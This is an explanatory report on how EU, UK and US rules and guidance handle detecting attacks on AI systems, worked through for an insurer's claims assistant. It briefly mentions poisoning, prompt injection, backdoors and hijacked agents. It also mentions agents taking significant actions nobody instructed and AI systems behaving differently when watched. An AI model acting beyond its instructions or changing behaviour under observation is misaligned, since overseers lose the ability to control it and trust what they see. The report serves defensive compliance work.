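The EU's AI Act contains the main binding rules on detecting attacks against AI. It defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name, and a "deployer" as anyone who uses a system in their work. An insurer that builds and uses its own assistant is both, even if it pays another company for the underlying model. The following duties apply to high-risk systems.

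| Article | Who must act | Duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its life | Which events and fields, except for some biometric systems |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system resist tampering and, where appropriate, include measures to detect poisoning, doctored inputs and attacks on confidentiality | Which detector to use, and how many attacks it may miss |
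| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system as its instructions direct, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider | How to look for a compromise that the instructions don't mention |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life | Whether the data must be able to reveal an attack |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them | Compromises that haven't caused serious harm |

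An amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 also concern only high-risk systems, so in practice they should apply from the same dates.

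These articles may never apply to the insurer's assistant, because the Act's list includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals but not handling claims for damaged cars. The plan in the first table would record more than Articles 12 and 26 require. It would be harder to judge whether the plan satisfied Article 15, because the Act sets no detection rate.

Other EU laws already apply. If the assistant emails a customer's policy to a stranger, data protection law generally gives the insurer 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authorities. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required most insurers to have ways to detect anomalous activity in their computer systems promptly, but it doesn't describe how to recognise a hijacked agent.

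Deadlines for reporting a breach or serious incident start when someone becomes aware of it, so an operator with poor detection may have fewer reports to make than one that looks carefully.

### What official advice adds

The NSA-led joint guidance is voluntary for most companies, though a contract or regulator could make parts of it compulsory. It is fairly specific about hashes, signatures and backups, but much less specific about how to recognise an attack. NSA recommends scanning continuously for tampering and using approved AI scanners "if and when available". The guidance also mentions drift and repetitive inputs as possible signs of compromise, but doesn't explain how to tell them from harmless changes.

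The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, has since turned it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. Under the code, operators "shall" log system and user actions but only "should" analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches, so an operator could meet the logging requirement without ever reviewing the logs.

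NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft has tables for six functions, including detection, response and recovery, and gives each desired outcome a priority from 1 to 3. The insurer could use these priorities to decide what to build first.

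The draft isn't binding, but Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may come to treat it as a benchmark for reasonable care. According to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST held further working sessions in April and May 2026 and was still reviewing comments. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order now tells US agencies to use for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

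NIST's work on monitoring deployed systems is also at an early stage. Rao and colleagues define security monitoring as measuring where a system is potentially vulnerable to attacks and misuse. An operator could fully meet that definition by looking for weaknesses without checking whether anyone had exploited them. The only barrier they list specifically under security is that an AI system may behave differently when it is being watched. They treat problems with incident reporting and information sharing as common to all kinds of monitoring.

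The October practices are more concrete, but they mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They also concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that actions caused by a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor don't count, because an adversary gave the instruction. Since an attack and a fault in the agent can look alike at first, the insurer should preserve the same evidence for both and classify the incident later.

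NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guide to AI and may add a part on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk reports that NIST will also examine how logging should change, which could lead to new guidance on telemetry, model lifecycle events and forensic evidence.
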